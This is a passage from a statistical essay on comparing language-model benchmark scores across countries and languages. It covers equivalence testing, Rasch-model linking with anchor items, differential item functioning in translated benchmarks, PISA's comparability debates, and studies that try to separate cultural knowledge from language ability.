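| From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5 mini, average of ten countries | 21.6 points |
| From the United States to India, average of ten models | 31.8 points |
| From direct requests to embedded scenarios, average of ten models | 33.3 points |

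All ten models did worse on the embedded scenarios than on the direct requests, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 points lower and Grok 4.20 scored 58 points lower. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 had similar scores on the direct requests, at 84.9% and 83.9%, but scored 64.4% and 25.4% on the scenarios. A benchmark that used only direct requests would not have shown most of the difference between them, and it could also fail to show a difference between countries.

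The drop has more than one possible cause. Choi and colleagues note that the two formats also differ in framing and length. They also deliberately chose tricky scenarios, so some drop was expected. Even the direct requests don't ask about the custom, so scores might be higher on a plain quiz question about it.

### How to show that a gap is negligible

A statistically non-significant result can't show that a gap is too small to matter, because a small study can easily miss a large gap. Cohen describes a review of 54 psychology articles, seven of which treated a non-significant result as confirmation that an effect did not exist. In those seven, the median chance of detecting a medium effect was 25%.

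An equivalence test is the right way to check whether a gap is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest gap that would affect the decision at hand, called the smallest effect of interest. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out a gap of that size or larger. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus and plus that size.

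In XL-SafetyBench, Claude Opus 4.6 detected the sensitivity in 87 American and 88 Korean scenarios. Suppose that a gap of less than five points would not matter. Even if all the scenarios are independent, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −9 to 7 points, so the data don't establish equivalence. If scenarios about the same sensitivity have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to about −14 to 12 points.

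If the true score were 87.5% for both countries, a researcher would need about 750 independent items per country to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within five percentage points. Narrowing the margin to one point would require 25 times as many items.

The researcher should choose the limit before seeing the results and justify it by its consequences. A limit that is reasonable in the middle of the scale may be far too generous near the top. With 3,000 items per country and scores of 97% for country A and 93% for country B, the 90% interval for the gap runs from 3.1 to 4.9 points. The two countries would count as equivalent under a five-point limit, although the model makes more than twice as many errors for B. At such high scores, it is safer to limit the error ratio, for example to no more than 1.25 times as many errors for B as for A.

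Dilution can also let a model pass the equivalence test despite a large gap on some items. In the example where 10% of the items are culture-specific, the gap on those items is 30 points, but the average gap is three points, which is within the five-point limit. Showing that cultural knowledge is equivalent therefore requires a separate test on the culture-specific items, with enough of them to give a narrow interval.

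## Testing whether two countries' sets are comparable

If a model scores 80% on country A's set and 65% on country B's, it may be weaker on B, or B's items may be harder. Adding more items can't distinguish these explanations. That requires assuming, for example, that some items are equally hard in both sets or that local people in both countries know their own country equally well.

### Why scores cannot separate ability from difficulty

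Written as a probability, with θ for ability and b for item difficulty, the Rasch model is:

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one logit higher and 88% when it is two logits higher. Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula. As Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) explain in *A Different View on DIF*, a researcher can therefore raise every ability in one group, and every item's difficulty for that group, by the same amount without changing how well the model fits the data. This means the researcher can't tell from the data whether a group has lower average ability or the test is uniformly harder for that group.

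The same applies to a language model that may have one ability on A's material and another on B's. Its loss from A to B has two parts:

loss in logits = (ability on A − ability on B) + (difficulty of B's items − difficulty of A's items)

Model 1 scores 80% on A's set and 65% on B's, a loss of 0.77 logits. Suppose Model 2 scores 75% and 70%, a loss of 0.25 logits. Both models answered the same items, so the difference in difficulty between the sets contributes equally to both losses and cancels when we subtract one from the other. From A to B, Model 1's ability therefore falls by 0.52 logits more than Model 2's.

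The size of either model's own country gap remains unknown because the table's three different assumptions about difficulty all predict the same four scores.

| Extra difficulty of B's items | Model 1's ability on B compared with A | Model 2's ability on B compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 lower | 0.25 lower |
| 0.25 | 0.52 lower | Equal |
| 0.77 | Equal | 0.52 higher |

Testing 100 more language models would give 100 more comparisons between models, but any row of the table could still be true. A researcher using standard software may not notice this. If they fit one Rasch model to both sets and give each language model a single ability, the software will return a definite estimate of how much harder B's items are, but only because they have assumed that every language model is equally able in both countries.

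The 0.52 is also imprecise. With 100 items per set, its standard error is about 0.46 logits if the four scores are independent, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4. Each set would need about 300 items for the interval to exclude zero.

These calculations treat all the items in a set as equally hard. When difficulties vary, the logit of the overall score only approximates ability minus average difficulty. Suppose a model's ability is 1.39 logits above the average difficulty of both sets. If A's items are all equally hard, the model scores 80%. If half of B's items are 1.5 logits easier than average and half are 1.5 logits harder, it scores 71%. The nine-point gap comes only from the wider spread of difficulty in B's set. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating each item's difficulty from many models' answers. If they have only total scores, the approximation is safest when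 difficulty varies by a similar amount in both sets.

### Linking two sets with anchor items

Anchor items appear in both sets, and the researcher assumes they are equally hard in both. If a model does worse on the anchors in one set, its ability must be lower there. Using anchors to put two sets on one scale is called linking.

Suppose a model scores 80% on the main items in country A's set, which is in Spanish, and 65% on those in country B's, which is in Basque. The gap is 15 points, or 0.77 logits. Both sets also include the same 40 arithmetic problems, each in its own language. The model solves 34 (85%) in Spanish and 32 (80%) in Basque, a difference of 0.35 logits. If the two versions are equally hard, the model's ability is 0.35 logits lower in Basque, and the other 0.42 logits of the main gap come from harder items in B's set. The model would score about 74% on a Basque set as easy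 as A's, so about six of the 15 points reflect ability and nine reflect difficulty.

Any mistake about the anchors carries over into the result. If clumsy translation made the Basque arithmetic problems 0.35 logits harder, the model is equally able in both languages and the whole 15-point gap comes from a difference in difficulty.

The number of anchors also matters. With 40 anchors and one model, the 0.35-logit estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 logits if the Spanish and Basque results are independent. Testing many models helps because the main sets differ in difficulty by the same amount for all of them. Averaging over 50 models would estimate that difference with a standard error of about 0.1 logits, but it would not correct for badly translated anchors.

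Anchors also measure only the abilities they require. Arithmetic problems can show that a model handles Basque less well than Spanish, and researchers can use a Rasch model to compare query languages in this way. But arithmetic problems can't show whether the model knows less about Basque customs. If it does, the calculation will treat the missing knowledge as extra difficulty in B's items. Anchors for country knowledge would have to be about A in one set and B in the other, such as questions about each country's largest city. Because these are different questions, researchers would have to argue that they are equally hard.

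Two reasonable choices of anchor can lead to opposite conclusions. Bechger and colleagues give an invented example in which pupils from the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school take the same three arithmetic items. The gap in difficulty between the second and third items is the same for both groups, but the difficulty of the first, 365 − 277, relative to those two differs between the groups. One researcher might use the second and third items as anchors because they form the largest stable set. Another might use the first because all the pupils should find it easy. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but half of the secondary pupils reach the pass mark under the first choice and about 10% under the second.

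*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice of anchors with a rule based on the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics. The rule selects the alignment of the two scales at which a few items differ greatly in difficulty and the rest hardly at all. This is sensible when most items have kept their difficulty. If translation made most of them harder by a similar amount, the rule would identify the unaffected items as the ones that differ.

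### Comparing the model with local people

Another approach is to give each country's set to people from that country and measure how far the model scores below them. For example, local people might score 92% on country A's set and 80% on country B's.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Local people's score | 92% | 80% |
| Model's score | 80% | 65% |
| Model's shortfall in logits | 1.06 | 0.77 |
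| Model's shortfall in percentage points | 12 | 15 |
| Model's errors for each local error | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The model's raw score is lower on B, which suggests that it is weaker there. But its gap to local people is larger in A when measured in logits or as an error ratio, and larger in B when measured in percentage points. A researcher should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results. Logits follow from the Rasch model, in which harder items lower everyone's logit by the same amount.

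This method assumes that people in A know A as well as people in B know B. Differences in recruitment can easily violate that assumption. If A's baseline comes from university graduates and B's from a cross-section of adults, the lower local score in B may reflect schooling instead of harder items. If graduates in B would have scored 88%, the model's shortfall in B would be 1.37 logits, and B would again be the country where the model does worse.

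Baselines need to be large too. If each item in the example has one answer from a local person and each set has 100 items, the difference between the two shortfalls is 0.29 logits with a standard error of about 0.55, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. Global PIQA's 15 human test-takers are far too few for adjusting one language's score against another's.

The method also assumes that whatever makes B's set harder for people makes it equally harder for models. This may be false, since a model may learn from Wikipedia a founding date that few residents remember, yet miss a greeting that every child knows because it is rarely written down. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out that test designers calibrate items on a particular human population, and that the results need not carry over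 to language models. They mainly dispute the claim that test scores reveal human traits such as personality in models. Using people only to judge how hard two sets are assumes less, but researchers should still check whether the items that people find hard are also hard for models.

If every item in B's set is harder for models than the human results predict, models have probably learned less about B than residents have, which is the gap the researcher wants to measure. A human baseline therefore shows for which country the model is further from local knowledge, which is slightly different from the original question of which country it knows more about.

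### When local people disagree about the answer

Disagreement within a country can lower the highest score a model can be expected to get. Suppose one author in each country writes the answer key from personal experience, and on each question 95% of people in country A would give the same answer, but only 70% in country B. A model that always gives the majority answer will match the key about 95% of the time in A and 70% in B, and it can't do better without information about the author's own views. Even a model with perfect information about both countries' customs would therefore score about 25 points lower in B.

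A model that scores 80% in A and 65% in B has reached 84% and 93% of those limits, respectively. Taking the answer key from a majority vote of a large local panel would raise the limit to 100% in both countries, but it would mark 30% of people in B as wrong about their own customs. Accepting several answers avoids this but makes guessing easier.

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, estimates how far people share one set of answers when no answer key exists. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied it to ten countries and 12 topics in the World Values Survey, which asks about beliefs and values. The calculation starts with the correlation between each pair of respondents' answers. If people share a set of answers, one underlying pattern will explain much of this agreement, and the share of variation it explains measures the strength of the consensus.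 A respondent's "competence" is how closely their answers follow the pattern. The consensus answer to each question is the average response, weighted toward more competent respondents.

Pothugunta and Lalor also put the survey questions to ten models, using six prompts for each country. They rounded the models' consensus answers to the nearest point on the response scale and compared them with those of the country's residents. On religious values and corruption, 80% to 100% of the answers matched, and on economic values about 30% did. The models also agreed with one another about corruption more than people did, with the main pattern explaining 12 to 23 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's.

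On some topics, models had higher competence scores than the average person. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a higher score reflects closer agreement with the majority, not better knowledge of the culture. A model that always gives the majority view can outscore most residents, because many of them hold a minority view on something.

Researchers who compare countries could measure how strongly people in each country agree before writing an answer key. If one pattern explains much of the variation in country A's answers but little in country B's, a single key suits A better. The study doesn't calculate the highest attainable score for any country, and its questions are about values, not facts. After correction for multiple tests, the rates at which models matched people's answers did not differ significantly between the five more ethnically diverse countries and the five less diverse ones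 on any topic, but a comparison of such small groups can detect only large differences.

Two features of the method also limit comparisons between countries. Pothugunta and Lalor scale competence against the top respondents in the same data, so a score of 0.8 may mean close agreement in one country and loose agreement in another. Averaging can produce a consensus answer that nobody gave, such as 3 on a five-point scale when half of a country's respondents answer 1 and the other half answer 5.

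### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Psychologists call a test measurement invariant when group membership makes no difference to the answers of people with the same level of the trait. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, g for the group and F for the distribution of answers. One weaker version, metric invariance, requires each item to be equally closely related to the trait in both groups, but allows an item to be easier for one group at every level of the trait. That is not enough for comparing average scores, because a group with easier items would appear to have higher ability.

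An item that breaks the rule has differential item functioning, or DIF. Suppose a question about tipping is harder than the anchors by 0.5 logits in English and 1.7 logits in Hindi. Its DIF is then 1.2 logits. A mistranslation or different tipping customs could cause this.

Tests for DIF compare items with one another. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, define DIF in terms of pairs of items because the data show how much harder one item is than another but not how hard either is on its own. If translation made all 100 items one logit harder, the differences between items would stay the same and the test would detect no DIF. Finding no DIF therefore shows that the items have kept their relative difficulty, but the translated set could still be harder overall.

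Even changing the format of the items can cause DIF. Bechger and colleagues analysed 15 items from an intelligence test that 424 twelve-year-olds took on a computer and 572 took on paper. The items looked the same in both formats, but about 22% of the comparisons between pairs of items differed significantly between the formats, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Using typed questions for one country and scanned exam pages for another could have a similar effect on a language model's results.

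### What PISA's experience shows

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, has faced these problems too. Its latest edition covers 91 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Reader's guide*. PISA's statisticians begin by assuming that each item is equally hard everywhere. Where an item fits that assumption badly for a country or language group, they estimate a separate difficulty there and stop using the item to link that group to the others. The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages* reports that more than 85% of the 2022 maths items kept their international difficulty in 115 of 125 groups.

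Sometimes the link fails. In the 2018 PISA tests, only 50% to 60% of the items carried over from earlier rounds were as difficult in Viet Nam as they were internationally. The OECD's *Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages* reports that investigators looked for data manipulation and marking errors and found neither. Multiple-choice questions were unexpectedly easy for Vietnamese students compared with open-ended ones, and the investigators concluded that the most plausible explanation was coaching on PISA-like questions. The OECD did not report Viet Nam's results on the common scale. A language model trained on questions resembling one country's set could show a similar pattern.

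PISA's critics think that the problem goes well beyond one country. Stewart (2013), in *Is Pisa fundamentally flawed*, reported on work by the statisticians Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen, who reanalysed the 2006 reading test. Kreiner said he could not find two items that worked the same way in all 56 countries, and he concluded that comparisons between countries were meaningless. Rankings varied widely with the group of questions used:

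| Country | Highest rank | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2nd | 25th |
| Denmark | 5th | 37th |
| Japan | 8th | 40th |
| United Kingdom | 14th | 30th |

Ray Adams, a technical adviser to the OECD, replied in 2011 that Kreiner had chosen small groups of questions with the most variation, and that the variation would even out across a large pool. Kreiner then repeated the analysis with PISA's own groupings and left out eight questions that had caused problems in some countries. The rankings in the table come from this later analysis.

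In *Attacks on Pisa are entirely unjustified* (TES, 2013), Andreas Schleicher of the OECD argued that some variation is inevitable because students who spend more time on algebra will do relatively well on algebra questions. A test without such differences, he argued, could cover only what every school teaches in the same way. He also objected that the critics had used one of 13 test booklets and, in some countries, data from as few as 250 students.

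Later checks support the OECD on the overall results. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used* (2019) describes a replication of the 2015 scores for OECD countries. Changing the weight or difficulty of questions, or leaving out those that students did not reach, mostly gave country results that correlated at around 0.99 with the originals. To check the 2018 science test, the OECD calculated each country's score from the 77 of 115 items that suited that country best. Using these items had little effect on most comparisons between countries.

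Both sides can be right, because item shifts partly cancel out when researchers average over many items. If the shifts are unrelated and have a standard deviation of one logit, a country's average over 14 items is typically off by about 0.27 logits, or six percentage points at 65% accuracy. Over 100 items, the error falls to 0.1 logits, or about two points. Countries in the middle of a ranking have similar scores, so even small errors can change their order. A correlation of 0.99 still allows a typical change of about two places in the middle of a table of 35 countries.

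Averaging doesn't help if most of the shifts go in the same direction. PISA has many items shared across countries that can be used to look for such problems, but two sets of locally written questions for language models may have none.

Removing every item with DIF can also smooth out important differences between countries, a concern that Stewart quotes from the statistician Harvey Goldstein. In a set about national customs, a DIF test might flag exactly the items that the researcher wanted to include.

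Zwitser, Glaser and Maris, in *Monitoring Countries in a Changing World*, suggest accepting DIF. They define the ability as performance on a large, agreed set of items and report summary statistics for it. PISA needs a statistical model for this because each student answers only some of the questions. A language model can answer them all, so a researcher could report its score on the agreed set. Any dispute would then be about whether the set covers the right material for both countries. A country's score could legitimately be lower because its tax rules are harder.

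### DIF in translated language-model benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, tested the translated maths problems in MGSM and exam questions in Global MMLU for differential item functioning (DIF). They collected 568,900 answers from about 100 models and estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language.

They first checked whether the same items were hard in every language. The average correlation between two languages' difficulty rankings was 0.50 for MGSM and 0.52 for Global MMLU. On MGSM, German and Russian agreed most closely, at 0.72, while French and Telugu reached only 0.19. They also fitted more complex statistical models that include an item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Discrimination hardly carried over between languages, with an average correlation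 of about 0.10, so an item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Thai.

To choose the anchor items that a DIF test needs, Dhar and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty in each language and calculated how much each item's rank varied across languages. They used the quarter of items with the most stable ranks as anchors (63 items for MGSM). They then aligned each language's difficulty scale with the English one using the anchors, and tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English. Because they ran many tests, they limited the expected share of false findings to 5%.

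| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages, including English | 11 | 7 |
| Items per language | 250 | 400 |
| Tested items with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

For a model with an even chance of answering an item correctly, these shifts changed that chance by about 22 percentage points on average across both benchmarks, and by about 38 points for items with significant DIF.

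Much of the Global MMLU result comes from Swahili, where 69% of the tested items had significant differential item functioning (DIF) and the average shift was 2.67 logits. In the other five languages, an average of 24% of tested items had significant DIF, with Spanish lowest at 21%. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest share, at 63%.

The percentages exclude the anchors. If none of the 63 MGSM anchors has DIF, about 36% of all 250 items do. The significance tests may also flag too many items, because they assume the models are independent, and many of them may be versions of the same few base models. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the size of the shifts. With 102 independent models, chance would produce an average shift of only about a quarter of a logit for items of medium difficulty.

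Dhar and colleagues say their method avoids assuming that models are equally able in both languages, but it assumes instead that the anchors are equally hard in both. Stable ranks are weak evidence for this, since an item can keep its rank while the whole test becomes harder. The easiest and hardest items also have less room to change rank, so the method may favour them as anchors, although their difficulty is the hardest to estimate.

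The study reports the size of the shifts but not their overall direction, so it doesn't show how much DIF distorts a language's total score. If the MGSM shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average size of 1.14 logits would move the mean difficulty of the 187 tested items by only about 0.1 logits. If most items became harder, the effect on the total score could be many times larger.

The results for different subjects are also hard to reconcile. Dhar and colleagues recommend treating science and technology questions as more stable across languages because their difficulty rankings agree more closely. Yet in their DIF test, science, technology, engineering and maths had the highest share of questions with significant DIF, at 45%, compared with 24% in the humanities. A researcher who chose science questions as anchors because of their rankings might be choosing many with DIF.

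All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, making them much smaller than today's leading systems. An awkward phrase in Swahili may cause errors in a small model but not in a large one. If so, DIF would be less common among leading models. A mistranslation that changes the correct answer would cause errors in both. Running the flagged items on larger models would help distinguish these cases. Repeating the full analysis would be harder, because there are far fewer than 100 independent leading models, and models that solve nearly every problem give little information about which problems are harder.

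Both benchmarks are also translations from English. The method needs the same item in both languages, so it can't test sets that local authors wrote separately for each country.

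## Separating culture from language and general ability

Suppose a model does worse on questions about Greek customs, asked in Greek, than on questions about American customs, asked in English. The cause may be weaker knowledge of Greece or weaker ability in Greek. To tell these two causes apart, researchers have to vary the language and the subject of the questions separately.

### Two kinds of question in two languages

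In a crossed design, researchers ask both culture-specific and culture-agnostic questions in English and in the local language. In a study of Greece, for example, they can measure how much a model's performance drops when culture-agnostic questions, such as those on chemistry, are in Greek instead of English. They can then check whether it drops as much on questions about Greece.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, turn this idea into three contrasts. With θ for the model's ability in logits:

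GlobalGap = θ(culture-agnostic, local language) − θ(culture-agnostic, English)

LocalGap = θ(culture-specific, local language) − θ(culture-specific, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

An invented example shows the subtraction.

| Questions | Score in English | Score in Greek | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-agnostic | 80% | 65% | GlobalGap = −0.77 |
| Culture-specific | 60% | 50% | LocalGap = −0.41 |

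The KnowledgeGap is −0.41 − (−0.77) = +0.36. The model does better in English on both kinds of question, but its score drops less in Greek when the questions are about Greece. If that drop had also been 0.77 logits, the model would have scored about 41% on the questions about Greece in Greek, instead of 50%.

Each gap compares the same questions in two languages, so their difficulty cancels. If translation leaves an item's difficulty b unchanged, the difference between its two logits in the Rasch model is:

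(θ_Greek − b) − (θ_English − b) = θ_Greek − θ_English

If every question about Greece were one logit harder, the scores would fall from 60% and 50% to about 36% and 27%, but the LocalGap would still be −0.41.

The second subtraction is also valid only if weak Greek lowers performance by the same number of logits on both kinds of question. A long chemistry problem may require more reading skill than a short question about the date of a festival. In that case, the KnowledgeGap would be positive even if the model could not access knowledge of Greek culture more easily in Greek.

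The result also depends on measuring in logits. Suppose switching to Greek lowers scores from 90% to 80% on culture-agnostic questions and from 60% to 50% on culture-specific ones. Both scores fall by ten points, but the KnowledgeGap is about +0.4 logits.

### What *The Masked Advantage* found

Zhang and colleagues tested 79 models on multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, each paired with a country or region. They took 2,058 culture-agnostic questions per language from Global MMLU, the translated exam set. The culture-specific questions came from regional benchmarks, and native speakers kept only those that needed local knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these into English, and the native speakers removed translations that lost meaning or were ambiguous. The final culture-specific sets range from 73 questions for Japanese to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean.

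On culture-agnostic questions, models did better in English than in any other language. The average GlobalGap was −0.79 logits, so the odds of a correct answer in the local language were less than half the odds in English. Even French and Chinese had average gaps of −0.37 and −0.44.

The LocalGap averaged +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French, but it was near zero or negative for most other languages. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. The table groups the languages by how much data researchers have for them, from level 1 (least) to level 4.

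| Level | Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

Averaged over the 13 languages, these figures give a LocalGap of about −0.04 and a KnowledgeGap of +0.75. Switching from English to another language lowered the models' scores a lot on general questions but hardly at all on questions about the local culture.

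The English advantage was smaller for better-resourced languages. Across the 13 languages, resource level correlated with the GlobalGap at 0.84 and with the LocalGap at 0.69. The correlation between resource level and the KnowledgeGap was −0.30, which is not clearly different from zero with so few languages.

The developer's home region mattered more for the KnowledgeGap. The next table compares models from each region with all other models on that region's language.

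| Developer's region and language | Models from the region | LocalGap, regional and other models | KnowledgeGap, regional and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chinese | 6 | +1.07 and +0.28 | +1.44 and +0.74 |
| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | 2 | +0.82 and −0.12 | +1.25 and +0.65 |
| France, French | 3 | +0.70 and +0.38 | +1.05 and +0.75 |
| Europe, four languages | 2 | +0.23 and +0.05 | +0.64 and +0.64 |

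The groups are small, and models from one company may share training data, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Their direction makes sense, since Chinese developers probably train on more Chinese text about China.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models that other developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five had a positive LocalGap, and on culture-agnostic questions they came closer to their English performance than general models did. The KnowledgeGap was 0.32 to 0.44 logits larger than for general models in Greek and Polish, but 0.16 logits smaller in Persian and Arabic. For the last two languages, adaptation seems to have improved language skills more than access to local knowledge.

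The four closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most culture-specific questions better in the local language even without correction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low score in a local language often reflects weak command of the language, which hides knowledge the model has.

### Originals and translations

That conclusion depends on translation leaving difficulty unchanged, and the design is especially sensitive to this assumption. The culture-agnostic questions began in English, so the local-language versions are translations. The culture-specific questions began in the local language, so the English versions are translations. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score in the first set and the English score in the second. Both errors raise the KnowledgeGap:

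measured KnowledgeGap = true KnowledgeGap + difficulty added by translating into the local language + difficulty added by translating into English

Translation could account for the whole average of +0.75 by adding less than 0.4 logits of difficulty in each direction. Because all the models answered the same translations, this added difficulty could also make the KnowledgeGap positive for nearly every model.

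Dhar and colleagues' DIF tests showed that translation often changes a question's difficulty. If these shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel out in the average. Even at the 1.5 logits typical of Global MMLU, they would typically move the average by only about 0.04 logits over 2,058 questions, and by about 0.2 over the 73 questions in the Japanese culture-specific set. A shift that affects most questions in the same direction is a bigger problem, and a DIF test can't rule it out.

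The choice of translator can shift a model's score. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models fine-tuned to choose among fixed options. The models answered questions from two benchmarks in English and in translations by humans and by a language model. They scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was significant in 12.

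| Benchmark | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (logical inference) | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |

Changing the translator moved the average score by about 0.45 logits on XNLI and about one logit on Belebele, which is as large as many of the KnowledgeGaps. Du and colleagues suggest that language models stay closer to the English wording when translating, which makes their translations easier for other models. Their results show that two translators can produce questions of clearly different difficulty, but not which translation is as hard as the original.

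In Zhang and colleagues' study, native speakers checked that the English translations kept the questions' meaning, but a translation can keep the meaning and still change the difficulty. For example, a Chinese question might quote a proverb that a model recognises in Chinese, and a faithful English version would lose the familiar wording. The original questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would favour English for Global MMLU and the local language for the regional exams.

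Guessing can also produce a positive KnowledgeGap, because the Rasch model has no term for it. Suppose that switching from English to Greek lowers the share of questions a model can solve from 80% to 65% on culture-agnostic questions and from 40% to 24% on harder culture-specific ones. The true drop is about 0.77 logits on both sets. If each question has four options and the model guesses when it can't solve one, it scores 85% in English and 74% in Greek on the first set, and 55% and 43% on the second. The measured gaps are then about −0.70 and −0.49 logits, which gives a KnowledgeGap of about +0.2 even though Greek gives the model no advantage on local knowledge.

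These problems weaken the finding that nearly all KnowledgeGaps are positive more than they weaken the comparisons between models. For example, Chinese models' KnowledgeGap on Chinese is 0.70 logits larger than that of other models. A translation that is equally hard for all models can't explain this difference, but training on the original exam questions could.

A good test would use culture-agnostic questions originally written in the local language. Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues discarded regional questions that didn't need local knowledge, so suitable questions may already exist. If models also do much better in English on those questions, translation is not the main cause of the GlobalGap.

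### Why a KnowledgeGap does not rank countries

Even a perfectly measured KnowledgeGap only compares how well a model answers questions about one country in two languages, so it doesn't show which country the model knows better. In the next example, the GlobalGap is −0.77 for both countries, and the two culture-specific sets are equally hard.

| | English | Local language | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
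|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90% | 90% | 0 | About +0.8 |
| Country B | 40% | 50% | About +0.4 | About +1.2 |

The model has far more knowledge of A, but B has the larger KnowledgeGap. In the study, Telugu and Nepali have the largest average KnowledgeGap of the four groups, mostly because their GlobalGap is very negative. This does not mean that models have the most knowledge of these regions.

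The study's ability estimates can't be compared between countries either, because the culture-specific sets have no questions in common. The unknown difference in difficulty between the sets cancels within each KnowledgeGap, but it affects any direct comparison of the abilities.

The KnowledgeGap is also unsuitable for choosing a query language. If the LocalGap is negative, the model answers questions about the local culture better in English, regardless of its KnowledgeGap.

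### Two controls in XL-SafetyBench

XL-SafetyBench includes two checks on language and general ability. In the first, Choi and colleagues compared English and local-language prompts for the ten leading models. English prompts lowered recognition for Spain, France and Germany by 0.9 to 6.3 points and raised it for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan by 1.3 to 4.2 points.

If three of the seven countries had declined for unrelated reasons, the chance that they would be exactly the three European ones would be 1 in 35. Choi and colleagues suggest that much of the commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing, is in English, so an English prompt helps models draw on it. They call this explanation tentative because the effects are small and cover only seven countries.

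English may help with Korean scenarios because models handle English better in general. A rough version of Zhang and colleagues' subtraction supports this explanation. In the languages of the four non-European countries, the ten models did 0.31 to 0.42 logits worse than in English on Global MMLU, but less than 0.2 logits worse on the cultural scenarios. The KnowledgeGap would therefore be positive for all four countries, even though the models did better on the scenarios in English. This estimate has the same weakness as Zhang and colleagues' own, because Global MMLU was originally written in English and the scenarios in the local languages.

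The query language can also explain only a small part of the gap between South Korea and Türkiye. In the local languages, average recognition was 21 points higher for South Korea. Prompting in English raised each country's score by between 1.3 and 4.2 points, so the gap in English must still be at least 18 points. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as harder Turkish scenarios or weaker knowledge of Türkiye.

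The second control tests whether general ability explains the cultural scores. Choi and colleagues compared these scores with the same models' accuracy on Global MMLU. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation was 0.84. It fell to 0.23 after they subtracted each model's average and each language's average from both sets of scores.

The first correlation is high largely because strong models did well on both tests. The second measures whether, for example, a model that scores higher in Korean on Global MMLU than its own average and the Korean average would predict also does unusually well on the Korean scenarios. This correlation is weak. Korean had the lowest average accuracy on Global MMLU, but South Korea had the second-highest cultural score. Across the ten languages, average scores on the two tests correlate at 0.59, but at only 0.10 without English.

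General ability alone therefore doesn't explain the differences between countries. The fall to 0.23 somewhat overstates this, because random error makes up more of what remains after the averages are removed. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, while the language averages span less than five points. Half of the questions were also culturally sensitive, so they didn't measure general ability alone.

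Choi and colleagues say that they still can't separate country from language. In the main results, a country's score combines at least three effects:

score = effect of the country's culture + effect of its language + effect of item difficulty

Every Korean scenario is in Korean, and no other country's scenarios are, so the effects of Korean culture and the Korean language can't be estimated separately from this data. Adding five points to one estimate and subtracting five from the other would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Testing more models or writing more Korean scenarios wouldn't separate the two effects. Seven countries also have English prompts, but these don't show how well the models would handle Japanese or Turkish scenarios in Korean.

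### Facts about nine countries in seven languages

In a fuller design, researchers ask about every country in every language, so they can hold the culture fixed and change the language, or the reverse. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses this design with everyday questions based on BLEnD. Zhang and colleagues report that the paper found local-language prompts generally helpful, but they object that questions made from templates may not reflect how people discuss local culture.

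XNationQA, described in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, applies the same idea to encyclopedic facts. It covers 1,760 wars, leaders, national parks and UNESCO heritage sites in nine countries. Each has four differently worded questions in each of seven languages, for a total of 49,280 questions. The questions have four answer options and ask when a war began, when a leader was born, or where a park or heritage site is.

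The eight main models were mostly small, and the strongest was GPT-4, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Models usually scored highest in English, often even on facts about a country where most people speak another language. GPT-4 located 97% of the national parks correctly in English and 60% in Chinese. Models generally did better in English, German, Spanish and Russian than in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, but averaged over all seven languages, they often scored higher on facts about China, India and Japan than on facts about Germany or Spain.

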